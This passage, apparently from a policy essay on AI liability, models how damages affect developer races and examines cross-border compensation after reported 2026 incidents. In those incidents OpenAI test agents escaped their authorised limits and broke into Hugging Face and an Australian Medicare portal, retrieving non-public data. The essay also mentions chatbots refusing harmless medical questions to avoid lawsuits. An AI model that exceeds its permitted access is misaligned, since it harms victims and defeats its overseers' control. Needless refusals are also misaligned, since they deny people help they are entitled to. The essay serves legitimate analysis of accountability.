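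Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, is more worried about uncertainty. In Weil's account, Frazier argues that society has not yet decided what to expect of AI companies, and that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply liability consistently. Small developers would suffer most from having to follow dozens of state laws. Frazier supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many of these laws. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained the proposal while Congress was considering it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) objects to singling out AI at all. It argues that general law already covers harmful conduct, and that heavier penalties for using AI would deter people from adopting it and favour rich organisations over start-ups and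 charities.

Weil replies that strict liability would remove much of the confusion, because a company would not have to learn what each state considers reasonable care. He also expects that if AI is as valuable as Frazier believes, it will attract plenty of investment even after developers start paying for accidents.

This second reply works only for benefits that a developer can charge for. Suppose a model would earn its developer $40 million, give other people $60 million in benefits and cause $50 million in expected harm. The world would gain $50 million from its release, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million, so it would not release the model. Weil would deal with such cases through grants, tax credits and prizes. A subsidy of just over $10 million would be enough, though the government would have to work out which models deserved one.

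The effect on small firms depends on who is liable. The Future of Life Institute says large developers already use contracts to shift responsibility to start-ups that build on their models, though the start-ups have little ability to test or fix those models. Strict liability for the developer would help these firms. A start-up that trains its own model would be worse off, since legal fees of $5 million would hardly matter to Google but could put a company with $10 million in the bank out of business.

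Ball doubts that software's protection from lawsuits will last, so he suggests compromises. Developers could keep some protection if they follow a regulator's rules or their industry's best practices. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) considers such protection risky, because nobody knows how large the dangers are or how well the precautions work. Ball's more unusual idea is for AI systems to negotiate a contract for each business customer. A developer might accept more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital, and in return it would be shielded from tort claims. The contract could include compensation for bystanders, but they would have no part in negotiating it and would lose their right to sue.

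Ball does not intend this system to cover catastrophes. He thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses, so liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them. He therefore agrees with the supporters of prevention about the largest accidents, for which he suggests collective insurance or technical standards. His fears about innovation mostly concern everyday claims.

### The two-player game with damages

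The invented game for two developers shows how large damages would have to be to stop a race. In the version where each player loses 200 in a disaster, both race. A liability rule would make a fast winner that causes a disaster pay its rival an amount, L.

If only one player is fast, it has an 8% chance of causing a disaster, so it expects to pay 0.08L and its safe rival expects to receive the same amount. If both are fast, each has a 5% chance of paying L and a 5% chance of receiving it. These cancel out, so each still expects 25.

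| A player's choice | If the rival is safe | If the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 4 + 0.08L |
| Fast | 56 − 0.08L | 25 |

Against a safe rival, speed is the better choice when 56 − 0.08L is more than 50, which means L is below 75. Against a fast rival, speed is better when 25 is more than 4 + 0.08L, which means L is below 262.5.

If damages (L) are below 75, they therefore have no effect on the race. A law that capped them at 50, for example, would only give the victim some money. Between 75 and 262.5, it is stable for both players to be safe or for both to be fast, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 262.5, each player does better by being safe, whatever the rival does.

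Full compensation would be 200, which falls in the middle range, where safety is possible but not ensured. A player that expects its rival to race would get 20 by being safe and 25 by racing too. To rule out the race, damages would have to be about 31% higher than the rival's loss, which is an argument for damages above full compensation even when the developer can pay in full.

Raising damages within the middle range still helps, because a player then needs less confidence that its rival will be safe before it chooses safety itself. The confidence it needs falls from about 87% at damages of 100 to about 33% at damages of 200.

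L is the amount a player expects to pay after a disaster, allowing for the chance that the victim loses in court. If victims win a judgment of 200 only a quarter of the time, L is 50, which doesn't change the outcome of the game. Safety becomes stable only if they win more than 37.5% of the time. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Victims would then have to prove negligence. Anat Lior, of Drexel University, told Axios that this may sometimes be easier than it sounds, since a court can infer fault without knowing how the software works, as when a driverless car runs a red light.

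In reality, most of the victims would be outsiders. If a fast winner paid only them, two racing players could no longer expect to recover their payments from each other. But a safe player would receive nothing from a fast rival either, so the payment would have to exceed 420 to make safety the better choice in every case. The prize is worth only 100, and the disaster destroys it. Unless the players had substantial assets of their own, they could not pay enough for liability to deter them.

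### What stricter liability did in other industries

An article in the National Law Review warned that changes in liability rules can have significant and unexpected effects on innovation. Economists have found effects in both directions. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs in the early 1980s. Higher liability costs went with more product research where those costs were low or moderate, but with less where they were very high. At the average cost in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%.

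This finding makes sense if companies respond to lawsuits by designing safer products, and it supports Weil's hope that liability would encourage safety research. But industries differ in many ways besides their liability costs, and the study can't show how high those costs would have to be to discourage AI research.

Medical implants provide a clearer case of harm to innovation. In 1990 a small company called Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Teflon for the implants. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than the sales had been worth. DuPont and other large suppliers then pulled back from the implant market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared implant patents with other medical device patents before and after these lawsuits. Implant patents fell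 by about 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' patents for new polymers did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers from such claims.

A general-purpose AI model resembles Teflon in that its developer cannot foresee every use and may earn little from the most dangerous ones. If the developer had to pay for every mistake by a medical chatbot built on its model, it might refuse to sell to hospitals without slowing its own research. The useful products Ball cares about would be lost, and the supporters of prevention would gain little. The comparison is weaker for an accident like the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was running the test itself and could have stopped it.

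For medical malpractice, researchers can compare American states that changed their laws at different times. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. Reforms that directly limited doctors' liability reduced medical spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used an American military rule that barred active-duty soldiers, but not their families, from suing over treatment in military hospitals. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced hospital spending by about 5%, again with no measurable harm to patients.

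Doctors who feared lawsuits therefore did more, but much of it seems to have been of little use. Other studies found that liability made patients safer. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Preventable injuries in their hospitals gradually became more common than in states without new caps. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that complications increased after states capped damages. Complications decreased after states stopped making one defendant pay for another's share of the fault, probably because doctors took more care when a wealthier hospital would no longer have to pay their share.

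AI developers could react to lawsuits much as doctors do. Adding warnings or making a chatbot refuse harmless medical questions is easy and might look good in court. Controlling an agent is harder to do and harder for a jury to judge. The birth records are also a reason for caution about making the leading AI companies jointly liable, since a careless company might rely on the others to pay. None of these studies can show how companies respond to the risk of a catastrophe, because doctors injure one patient at a time and insurers can nearly always cover the damages.

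After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the limit on the owner's liability for a large tanker from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's volume) and removed the limit for gross negligence. Large spills then became rarer. According to ITOPF, an organisation that advises shipowners on spills, spills of more than 700 tonnes averaged about 25 a year worldwide in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s.

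This is only limited evidence for liability. The largest fall came before the Act, and the figures cover the whole world, while the Act applied only in American waters. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage*, estimated that a double hull reduced the size of a spill by 62% on average in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents. Some of the improvement therefore came from the kind of rule that supporters of prevention want. For AI, the Act is mainly useful as an example of a government adopting liability and preventive rules together.

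Companies can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work to smaller companies. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied American industries that exposed workers to substances such as carcinogens. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the country by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A small company can go bankrupt without bankrupting its larger customers. This complicates the claim that liability favours big firms, since a large AI developer might leave its riskiest experiments to a contractor with few assets. Making the developer liable for experiments it commissioned would remove that option.

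### What developers have had to pay

So far, damages have been small compared with the largest developers' revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, and has grown considerably since. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, but gave no total for the damages. These cases would have to cost OpenAI an average of nearly $17 million each to reach 1% of $20 billion.

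California's claim for civil penalties could be smaller still. If a court counted each of the 80 or so cases of lost control as one violation, at $2,500 per violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. OpenAI earned that in just over five minutes at its 2025 rate. A court might count many more violations, and an order to give up profits could cost far more.

In August 2025, an American jury ordered Tesla to pay a larger sum, about $243 million, over a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes the case as the first in which an American jury found a carmaker liable for such a crash. The award included $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The total was about 0.25% of the company's 2024 revenue.

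The largest payment by an AI developer was to settle a copyright dispute, not to compensate for an accident. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of copying their books from pirate libraries. That was up to 30% of its annualised revenue, which had just passed $5 billion, but Anthropic had announced $13 billion of new investment days earlier. A company that investors expect to grow quickly can survive a bill that would ruin an ordinary business of the same size.

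Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, was less able to absorb its legal costs. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle a case brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using a chatbot heavily, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company settled five cases that year and stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. This restriction is better evidence that lawsuits can change a product than anything in the OpenAI cases, though regulators were also dealing with the company.

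Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. In its court papers, the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Lawsuits probably contributed, but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasised the cost of developing the product. The company owed more than $50 million and listed assets of $50 million to $100 million. People with unsettled claims may have to share what is left with its other creditors. Damages may therefore change smaller companies the most, even though those companies are the least able to pay them.

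### What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI slowed down in 2026 without having paid damages to Hugging Face. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident in September, it announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools, the Associated Press reported. It then shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Reuters. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

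Lawsuits do not explain the timing well, because LASST sued OpenAI in September and Bonta sued it in November, both after the first pause. OpenAI may still have been expecting lawsuits. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. Companies usually take such a request as a sign that an investigation may follow.

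OpenAI also had reason to act to protect its reputation. It was preparing to sell shares, and business customers are unlikely to trust agents that have broken into other companies. Politicians were also considering new laws, so restraint might have helped OpenAI to influence them or to argue that it could regulate itself. But a smaller gesture, such as publishing a new policy, might also have served these aims, whereas delaying a flagship model gives competitors a chance to win OpenAI's customers.

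Concern about safety fits the details better. The pauses followed particular failures and covered the kinds of work in which those failures had occurred. GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI said it would resume the paused work only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. But the explanations overlap. Once a company knows that its agents have escaped, a jury is much more likely to see a second accident as reckless, so even a developer that cared only about damages would have reason to stop. OpenAI's internal records, if they come out in the California case, could show how much its executives worried about lawsuits when they decided to pause.

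The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes slow down alone, which no player with D at 200 would do in the invented game. OpenAI may have feared an accident more than such a player would, or it may have thought it would lose little of its lead in a few weeks. A pause of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the years of delay under the common rule in Gan's model.

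## Whether a victim in another country could collect

The threat of damages gives a developer little reason to slow down if its victims can't collect. Hugging Face and OpenAI are in the same country and legal system. But in June 2026, another of OpenAI's agents broke into a government website in Australia, where a victim would face several more obstacles to collecting.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an agent by having it research medicine spending on the internet. The agent was looking for how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. It did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency,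 it broke into a statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It also retrieved non-public statistics, which were totals that did not describe individual patients. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details, had deleted anything, or had kept its access. The company later disclosed that its agents had also retrieved configuration information and survey totals from a Victorian health reporting system.

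OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office first heard of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before that "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

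Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to *OpenAI przeprasza*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, he said that staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident, and it had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of its records and found no similar access to Australian government systems.

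On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, the full text of which remains secret. He said Australia would require AI companies to report such incidents and would create a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It is also considering a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

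By 1 December, none of this had led to any publicly known charge against OpenAI, claim for damages or payment to Australia over the breach. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reporting. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties.

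### Learning of the harm and tracing it

Australia's systems did not detect the breach, as Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government knew about it only because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that it was up to them whether to notify victims and said they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

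A victim who learns of a breach late may find that some of the evidence is gone, since many organisations delete old computer logs to save space. The time limit for suing may also have started to run. In New South Wales, a claimant generally has six years from the date of the damage to sue for negligence over lost or damaged property, even if they were unaware of the damage for some of that time.

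A reporting law would help with this. The Australian review suggested protecting companies that report promptly, much as existing rules limit how Australia's cyber agencies may use what a company tells them about an attack. Such protection could encourage honesty, but if it also kept the report from the victim, the victim would know about the harm and still lack the evidence to sue.

When a victim notices a break-in, its logs may show only the address of a rented computer in a data centre. The victim may then need a court order to make the data centre's owner identify the customer, who could be a developer or someone using a developer's product. OpenAI could connect the Medicare breach to a particular test because it had kept records of what its agents did, but Services Australia had no access to those records.

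A US federal statute lets someone involved in a foreign case, or seriously preparing one, ask an American court for documents from a company in its district. An Australian claimant could use it to request an AI agent's records from OpenAI in California. But the judge can refuse or narrow the request, and the claimant has to know which company to ask.

### Proving fault and a loss that counts

No person told OpenAI's agent to break into the portal, which makes a criminal case difficult. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed it had the intent or knowledge. Kwon's statement that the models had acted in ways "they were not directed to" would help OpenAI in such a case.

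A lack of intent would be a much less useful defence against a civil claim for negligence, which does not require proof of intent. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting its computers from the internet. OpenAI could reply that the agent needed the internet for its research. A court would then probably ask whether OpenAI should have watched the agent more closely.

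After the breach, OpenAI began monitoring its tests in real time, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. A claimant who argued that the company should have done so earlier would have to show that a careful developer would have had the alarm in June. Under New South Wales law, taking a precaution after an accident is not in itself an admission of liability, because treating it as one would discourage companies from fixing their mistakes.

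Even if OpenAI was careless, the Australian government may have suffered little loss that a court would compensate. The agent injured nobody and apparently destroyed nothing. The main cost was the time officials spent investigating, and the government has not published a figure for it. Canada faced the same problem after the Cosmos 954 crash and did not claim the salaries it would have had to pay anyway. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the Australian government also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer system, but OpenAI could argue that the old system needed replacing regardless.

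Courts are especially wary of claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damaged property, because they fear that one careless act could make the defendant liable to an endless number of people. Australian courts make exceptions. After a dredge broke an oil pipeline, the High Court ruled in 1976 that the oil company Caltex could recover the cost of transporting its products another way, although it did not own the pipeline. The dredge's operators had a chart that showed the pipeline leading to Caltex's terminal, so they could have foreseen harm to that particular company. An AI developer can foresee that a runaway agent might hurt someone, but it usually has no information pointing to a particular victim, such as a Medicare portal or a Kenyan hospital.

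### Finding a court and choosing the law

An Australian court could probably hear a claim about an intrusion into an Australian computer, because court rules there generally let a claimant sue a foreign company if the claimant suffered damage in Australia. The company can still ask the court to halt the case by arguing that Australia is a clearly inappropriate place to hear it.

OpenAI could cite *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), in which an Australian business sued a Missouri accountant over his advice. Australia's High Court halted the case because the alleged carelessness had taken place in Missouri. OpenAI could similarly say that its engineers designed and supervised the test in California. But an older case about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, seems closer to this one, in which OpenAI's agent did its harm on an Australian computer. A British company supplied the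 drug, and a pregnant woman took it in New South Wales. In 1971, Britain's Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the wrong had occurred in New South Wales because the company should have warned her there.

The place of the wrong also determines which country's law an Australian court applies. Courts in the European Union generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, while California's courts weigh the interests of the states or countries involved. The choice of law could decide the case, because a victim may be able to recover clean-up costs under one country's law but not another's. A business that uses the developer's product may have agreed to terms that send disputes to a particular court, but a bystander normally has not.

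A foreign victim might prefer to sue in the developer's country, where the company keeps its records and assets. American courts have power over a company based in their state, but a judge can dismiss the case if a foreign court would be more suitable. In 1986, a federal judge in New York dismissed the Bhopal gas disaster victims' claims against Union Carbide for this reason, on the condition that the company accept the authority of the Indian courts. India had asked for more than $3 billion, and settled in 1989 for $470 million.

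### Collecting the money

If an Australian court ordered OpenAI to pay and the company refused, the claimant could try to seize its Australian assets, perhaps including money that Australian customers owed it. To collect more, the claimant would have to go to court in the United States, which has no treaty with Australia on enforcing such judgments.

Under a state statute, California courts generally enforce a foreign court's final order to pay money. They can refuse if the foreign system was unfair or the judgment violates California's public policy. They also check whether the foreign court had proper authority over the defendant, which American courts usually decide by asking whether the company deliberately directed its activities at the place where it is being sued. Accidents raise an unusual problem under this standard. OpenAI sells its products in Australia, but those sales had little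 to do with the test, and nobody at the company chose the Medicare portal as a target. OpenAI's objection to the Australian court's authority would be weaker if it had defended the case there.

The California statute does not cover fines and other penalties, so Australia's planned regulator may have to rely on what a company owns in Australia or hopes to do there. OpenAI, for example, has announced a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney with the Australian firm NextDC. The project still needed approval from state authorities when TimesLIVE carried a Reuters report on the breach. OpenAI has a strong reason to stay on good terms with a government that can affect the project, but an Australian clinic has no such leverage over the company.

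Chevron's dispute in Ecuador shows how long a company can resist payment. In 2011, an Ecuadorian court found the company liable for oil pollution in the Amazon, and the country's highest court later set the damages at about $9.5 billion. Chevron had few assets in Ecuador. An American judge found that the claimants' lawyers had won through fraud and bribery, and barred them from enforcing the judgment in the United States. The claimants also tried to collect from Chevron's Canadian subsidiary, but Canadian courts held that it was a separate company and did not owe the debt. The claimants have never collected the award. The fraud makes this case unusual, but an AI developer could also put its foreign business into separate subsidiaries.

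The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to make it easier to enforce court judgments abroad. The United States has signed it but not ratified it, and even ratification might not help much after an AI accident. For most accident claims, the convention requires physical injury or damage to tangible property, so stolen data would not qualify. It also requires that the act that directly caused the harm occurred in the country whose court gave the judgment. A developer might argue that the relevant act was its decision to run the test, which it made in its own country.

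To collect, a victim must learn of the harm, trace it, prove fault, show a compensable loss, find a court, have a favourable law apply, and enforce the judgment. If the chance of getting past each of these seven obstacles is 80%, the chance of collecting is only 21%. A victim who has already traced the harm has a 33% chance, so suing over a $1 million loss makes sense only if the case costs less than about $330,000.

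In the ten-billion-dollar example, assume that victims in the developer's own country always collect in full. The firm's expected cost of releasing the model without testing is $20 million, plus whatever foreign victims collect of their $80 million expected loss. If they collect 21%, the total is about $37 million, so the firm would rather spend $30 million on testing. If the chance of success at each step drops to 70%, foreign victims collect only 8% and the total falls to about $27 million, so the firm would skip the testing. Modest improvements, such as a duty to notify victims and a right to see records, could therefore affect a developer's decision even if most victims still went unpaid.

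### Harder cases than Medicare

Now suppose the agent had been running on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change, and an unknown user had altered it. The developer would have no record of what the agent did, and Australia would never have received an email. Investigators might recognise the model from traces in the victim's logs, but they still would not know who had used it. The victim could still sue the original developer for releasing the model carelessly. The developer would argue that the user's changes caused the accident, and a court would be more likely to agree if the user had deliberately removed the safeguards. A common fund could pay the victim even if nobody found the user.

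A victim who can name the developer would still find it hard to collect if the developer's country refuses to enforce the judgment. The victim would have to look for the developer's bank accounts, computers or unpaid customer bills in other countries, and a company that gives its models away may have none of these. The victim's government could require developers to buy local insurance before selling there. Under the oil spill rules, victims can sue a tanker's insurer directly, and a similar rule for AI would let victims collect at home. But the insurance requirement would not help against a developer that had never sold anything in the country, even though its agents could still reach computers there.

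A victim in a country with few legal resources may never obtain a judgment to enforce. The hospital in Kenya would need computer experts and lawyers in at least two countries, and would have to pay them long before it received any damages. Britain's Supreme Court considered a similar difficulty in 2019, when more than 1,800 Zambian villagers wanted to sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from a copper mine. The court thought Zambia was the natural place for the case but let the villagers sue in England, because they probably could not have paid for the case in Zambia or found lawyers there with enough experience and resources. The company settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

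That decision helped the villagers because Vedanta's parent company was English. A victim of an American developer would have to persuade an American judge to hear the case, and the judge may consider a foreign court adequate even if it offers much less than an American one. The villagers also had many similar claims, which makes a case more attractive to a law firm that gets paid only if it wins. A single clinic with $50,000 of damage would struggle to find a lawyer on those terms.

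### The European Union's new rules

People in the European Union can avoid some of these problems. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness.

A patient in France who is injured by following the advice of an American company's medical chatbot can claim against the company, even though it is based outside the EU. The patient can also claim against the chatbot's European importer or the company's authorised representative, someone in the EU appointed in writing to act for it. If a physical product has neither, the firm that stores and ships it can be liable instead. If the patient cannot identify any of these, a distributor can also be liable if it does not name one within a month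 of being asked. A French judgment against any of them can be enforced throughout the EU, so the patient may never need to go to an American court.

This works better for physical goods than for chatbots, because software sold directly over the internet may have no importer. The EU's AI Act does require many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who might also count as a representative under the directive. But the representative could be a small firm with little money, and the directive does not require it to carry insurance. A patient with a large claim might still have to pursue the American company.

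The directive covers only certain losses, and only those of natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies or public bodies):

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data that nobody uses for work | Yes |
| A company's or government's own losses | No |
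| Lost money without an injury or damage of the kinds above | No |
| A breach of privacy or discrimination alone | No |

An injured patient can also claim for resulting losses such as missed wages. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, and the new one removes that option.

A European version of Services Australia or Hugging Face would get nothing under these rules, which compensate only natural persons. The Hugging Face attack also involved a research prototype, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. The directive is therefore useful for accidents with products that people buy and use, but not for an agent that escapes from an internal test.

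Its evidence rules address the difficulty of looking inside an AI system. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective if the company refuses, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

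The company also has several defences. It can argue that the defect probably did not exist when it released the chatbot. This defence is not available if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, that was under the company's control. The company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could be important for AI because even the developer may not understand why a model behaves as it does. But this argument fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the company did not know about it, and individual countries can remove the defence. If the patient was partly to blame, the court can reduce the payment.

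Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, so responsibility can move to them. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial chatbot can still be liable for a defect in it, so the French patient would usually have someone to sue, while a person harmed by an anonymous user would not.

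Victims whom the directive does not cover can still bring fault claims under national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made some of these claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's proven fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

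Each country's own rules on fault therefore still apply. French law in principle compensates any loss that someone's fault causes, including purely financial loss. The main German rule on negligence protects listed interests such as health and property, so it generally excludes purely financial loss. If a runaway AI agent forced a French company and a German one to spend the same amount on cleaning up, the French company might well have the better claim.

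## Whether rival states would agree to share the cost

A treaty could give the French and German companies the same claim against an American developer and oblige American courts to enforce it. But the United States would have to agree, knowing that its own companies would pay more. China would face the same choice over its developers. Most other countries build no leading models, so they would expect to receive money under the treaty far more often than they paid it.

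### What each side could offer

In the ten-billion-dollar example, the home state expects to lose $20 million from the release, and other countries expect to lose $80 million. Suppose a treaty makes the home state liable for the whole loss, so it orders the $30 million of testing. The home state, including its developer, is then $10 million worse off than without the treaty, while the other countries are $80 million better off. The home state would refuse to sign without compensation, but any payment from the other countries between $10 million and $80 million would leave both sides better off.

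User states could offer developers' home states legal certainty, rather than money, for joining a treaty. A developer with customers in 100 countries may face 100 sets of liability rules, which a treaty could replace with one rule, one court and perhaps a limit on damages. The United States ratified the nuclear Convention on Supplementary Compensation in 2008 partly because American reactor suppliers wanted protection from lawsuits abroad. The convention protected them by making the plant's operator, often a foreign utility, solely liable. An AI treaty that channelled claims to the developer would instead place liability on American AI companies, so they would probably want a low cap on damages before they supported it. User states could also promise easier access to their markets for developers whose home states had joined.

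Home states have a further reason to join if a model released in one can harm another. Suppose two home states each have a developer about to release a model like the one in the example, and each state expects to lose $30 million from the other's release. The table shows one state's expected cost in millions of dollars.

| This state's choice | If the other skips testing | If the other orders testing |
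|---|---|---|
| Skip testing | 50 | 20 |
| Order testing | 60 | 30 |

Each state saves $10 million by skipping the testing, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both skip it and each expects to lose $50 million. A treaty requiring both to order the testing would cut the cost to $30 million each, even if user states offered nothing. The treaty would stop being worthwhile if each expected to lose less than $10 million from the other's release. Agreement therefore depends largely on whether American and Chinese officials think the other country's accidents could do serious damage at home.

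### Treaties that states joined, and treaties they did not

States have faced this bargain before with other dangerous industries. The numbers of parties below are approximate for the two treaties in force.

| Treaty | Year | In force? | Parties | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Liability Convention | 1972 | Since 1972 | About 100 | Launching states |
| Oil fund convention (current version) | 1992 | Since 1996 | Just over 120 | Companies that receive oil |
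| Lugano Convention on dangerous activities | 1993 | No | 0 of the 3 needed | Operators |
| Basel liability protocol on hazardous waste | 1999 | No | 12 of the 20 needed | Exporters, then disposal firms |
| Protocol on industrial accidents | 2003 | No | 1 of the 16 needed | Operators |

The oil treaties began after the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967 and polluted British and French beaches. Governments agreed on the first shipowner liability treaty two years later. Joining cost governments little because shipowners and oil companies would pay. The treaty limited what shipowners could owe, and their insurers already knew how to cover ships.

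The rules also reach shipowners from countries that stay out. A member state must check that any tanker entering or leaving its ports has the required insurance, wherever the ship is registered. This may be why the oil scheme has worked without the world's two largest economies. The United States never joined, largely because Congress thought the limits too low and its coastal states wanted to keep their own stricter laws. China belongs to the shipowner treaty but has applied the fund treaty only to Hong Kong.

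The United States, Russia and China all belong to the space treaty, and an AI treaty would need all three even more. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the space treaty during the Cold War, when each could have suffered damage from the other's satellites, and both expected such damage to be rare. They promised to pay for damage but gave up little control over disputes. If the two sides cannot settle a claim, either can ask for a commission to decide it, but the decision is binding only if both have agreed that it will be.

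The Basel Convention, which regulates trade in hazardous waste, has more than 190 parties, but only 12 have joined its liability protocol, most of them developing countries. The protocol would make the exporter strictly liable until a disposal firm took over the waste. Rich countries produced much of the waste that worried the protocol's supporters, so their companies expected to pay. Developing countries had wanted a permanent compensation fund but did not get one. Exporters would have needed insurance or another financial guarantee, which was hard to arrange for waste that might cause harm many years later.

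Hungary is the only party to the 2003 protocol on industrial accidents. Three years earlier, a dam at a Romanian gold mine had burst and sent water containing cyanide down the Tisza river into Hungary, where it killed more than 1,000 tonnes of fish. Romania has not joined the protocol. Many other governments signed it but did not ratify it, perhaps because the European Union's own environmental liability rules, adopted in 2004, made it seem less urgent. Those rules do not compensate private victims.

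The Lugano Convention was more demanding than the others. It would have imposed strict liability on many industries at once, with no general cap on damages. Nine countries signed it, but none ratified it. A country that joined before its neighbours would have raised costs for its own factories but not for theirs.

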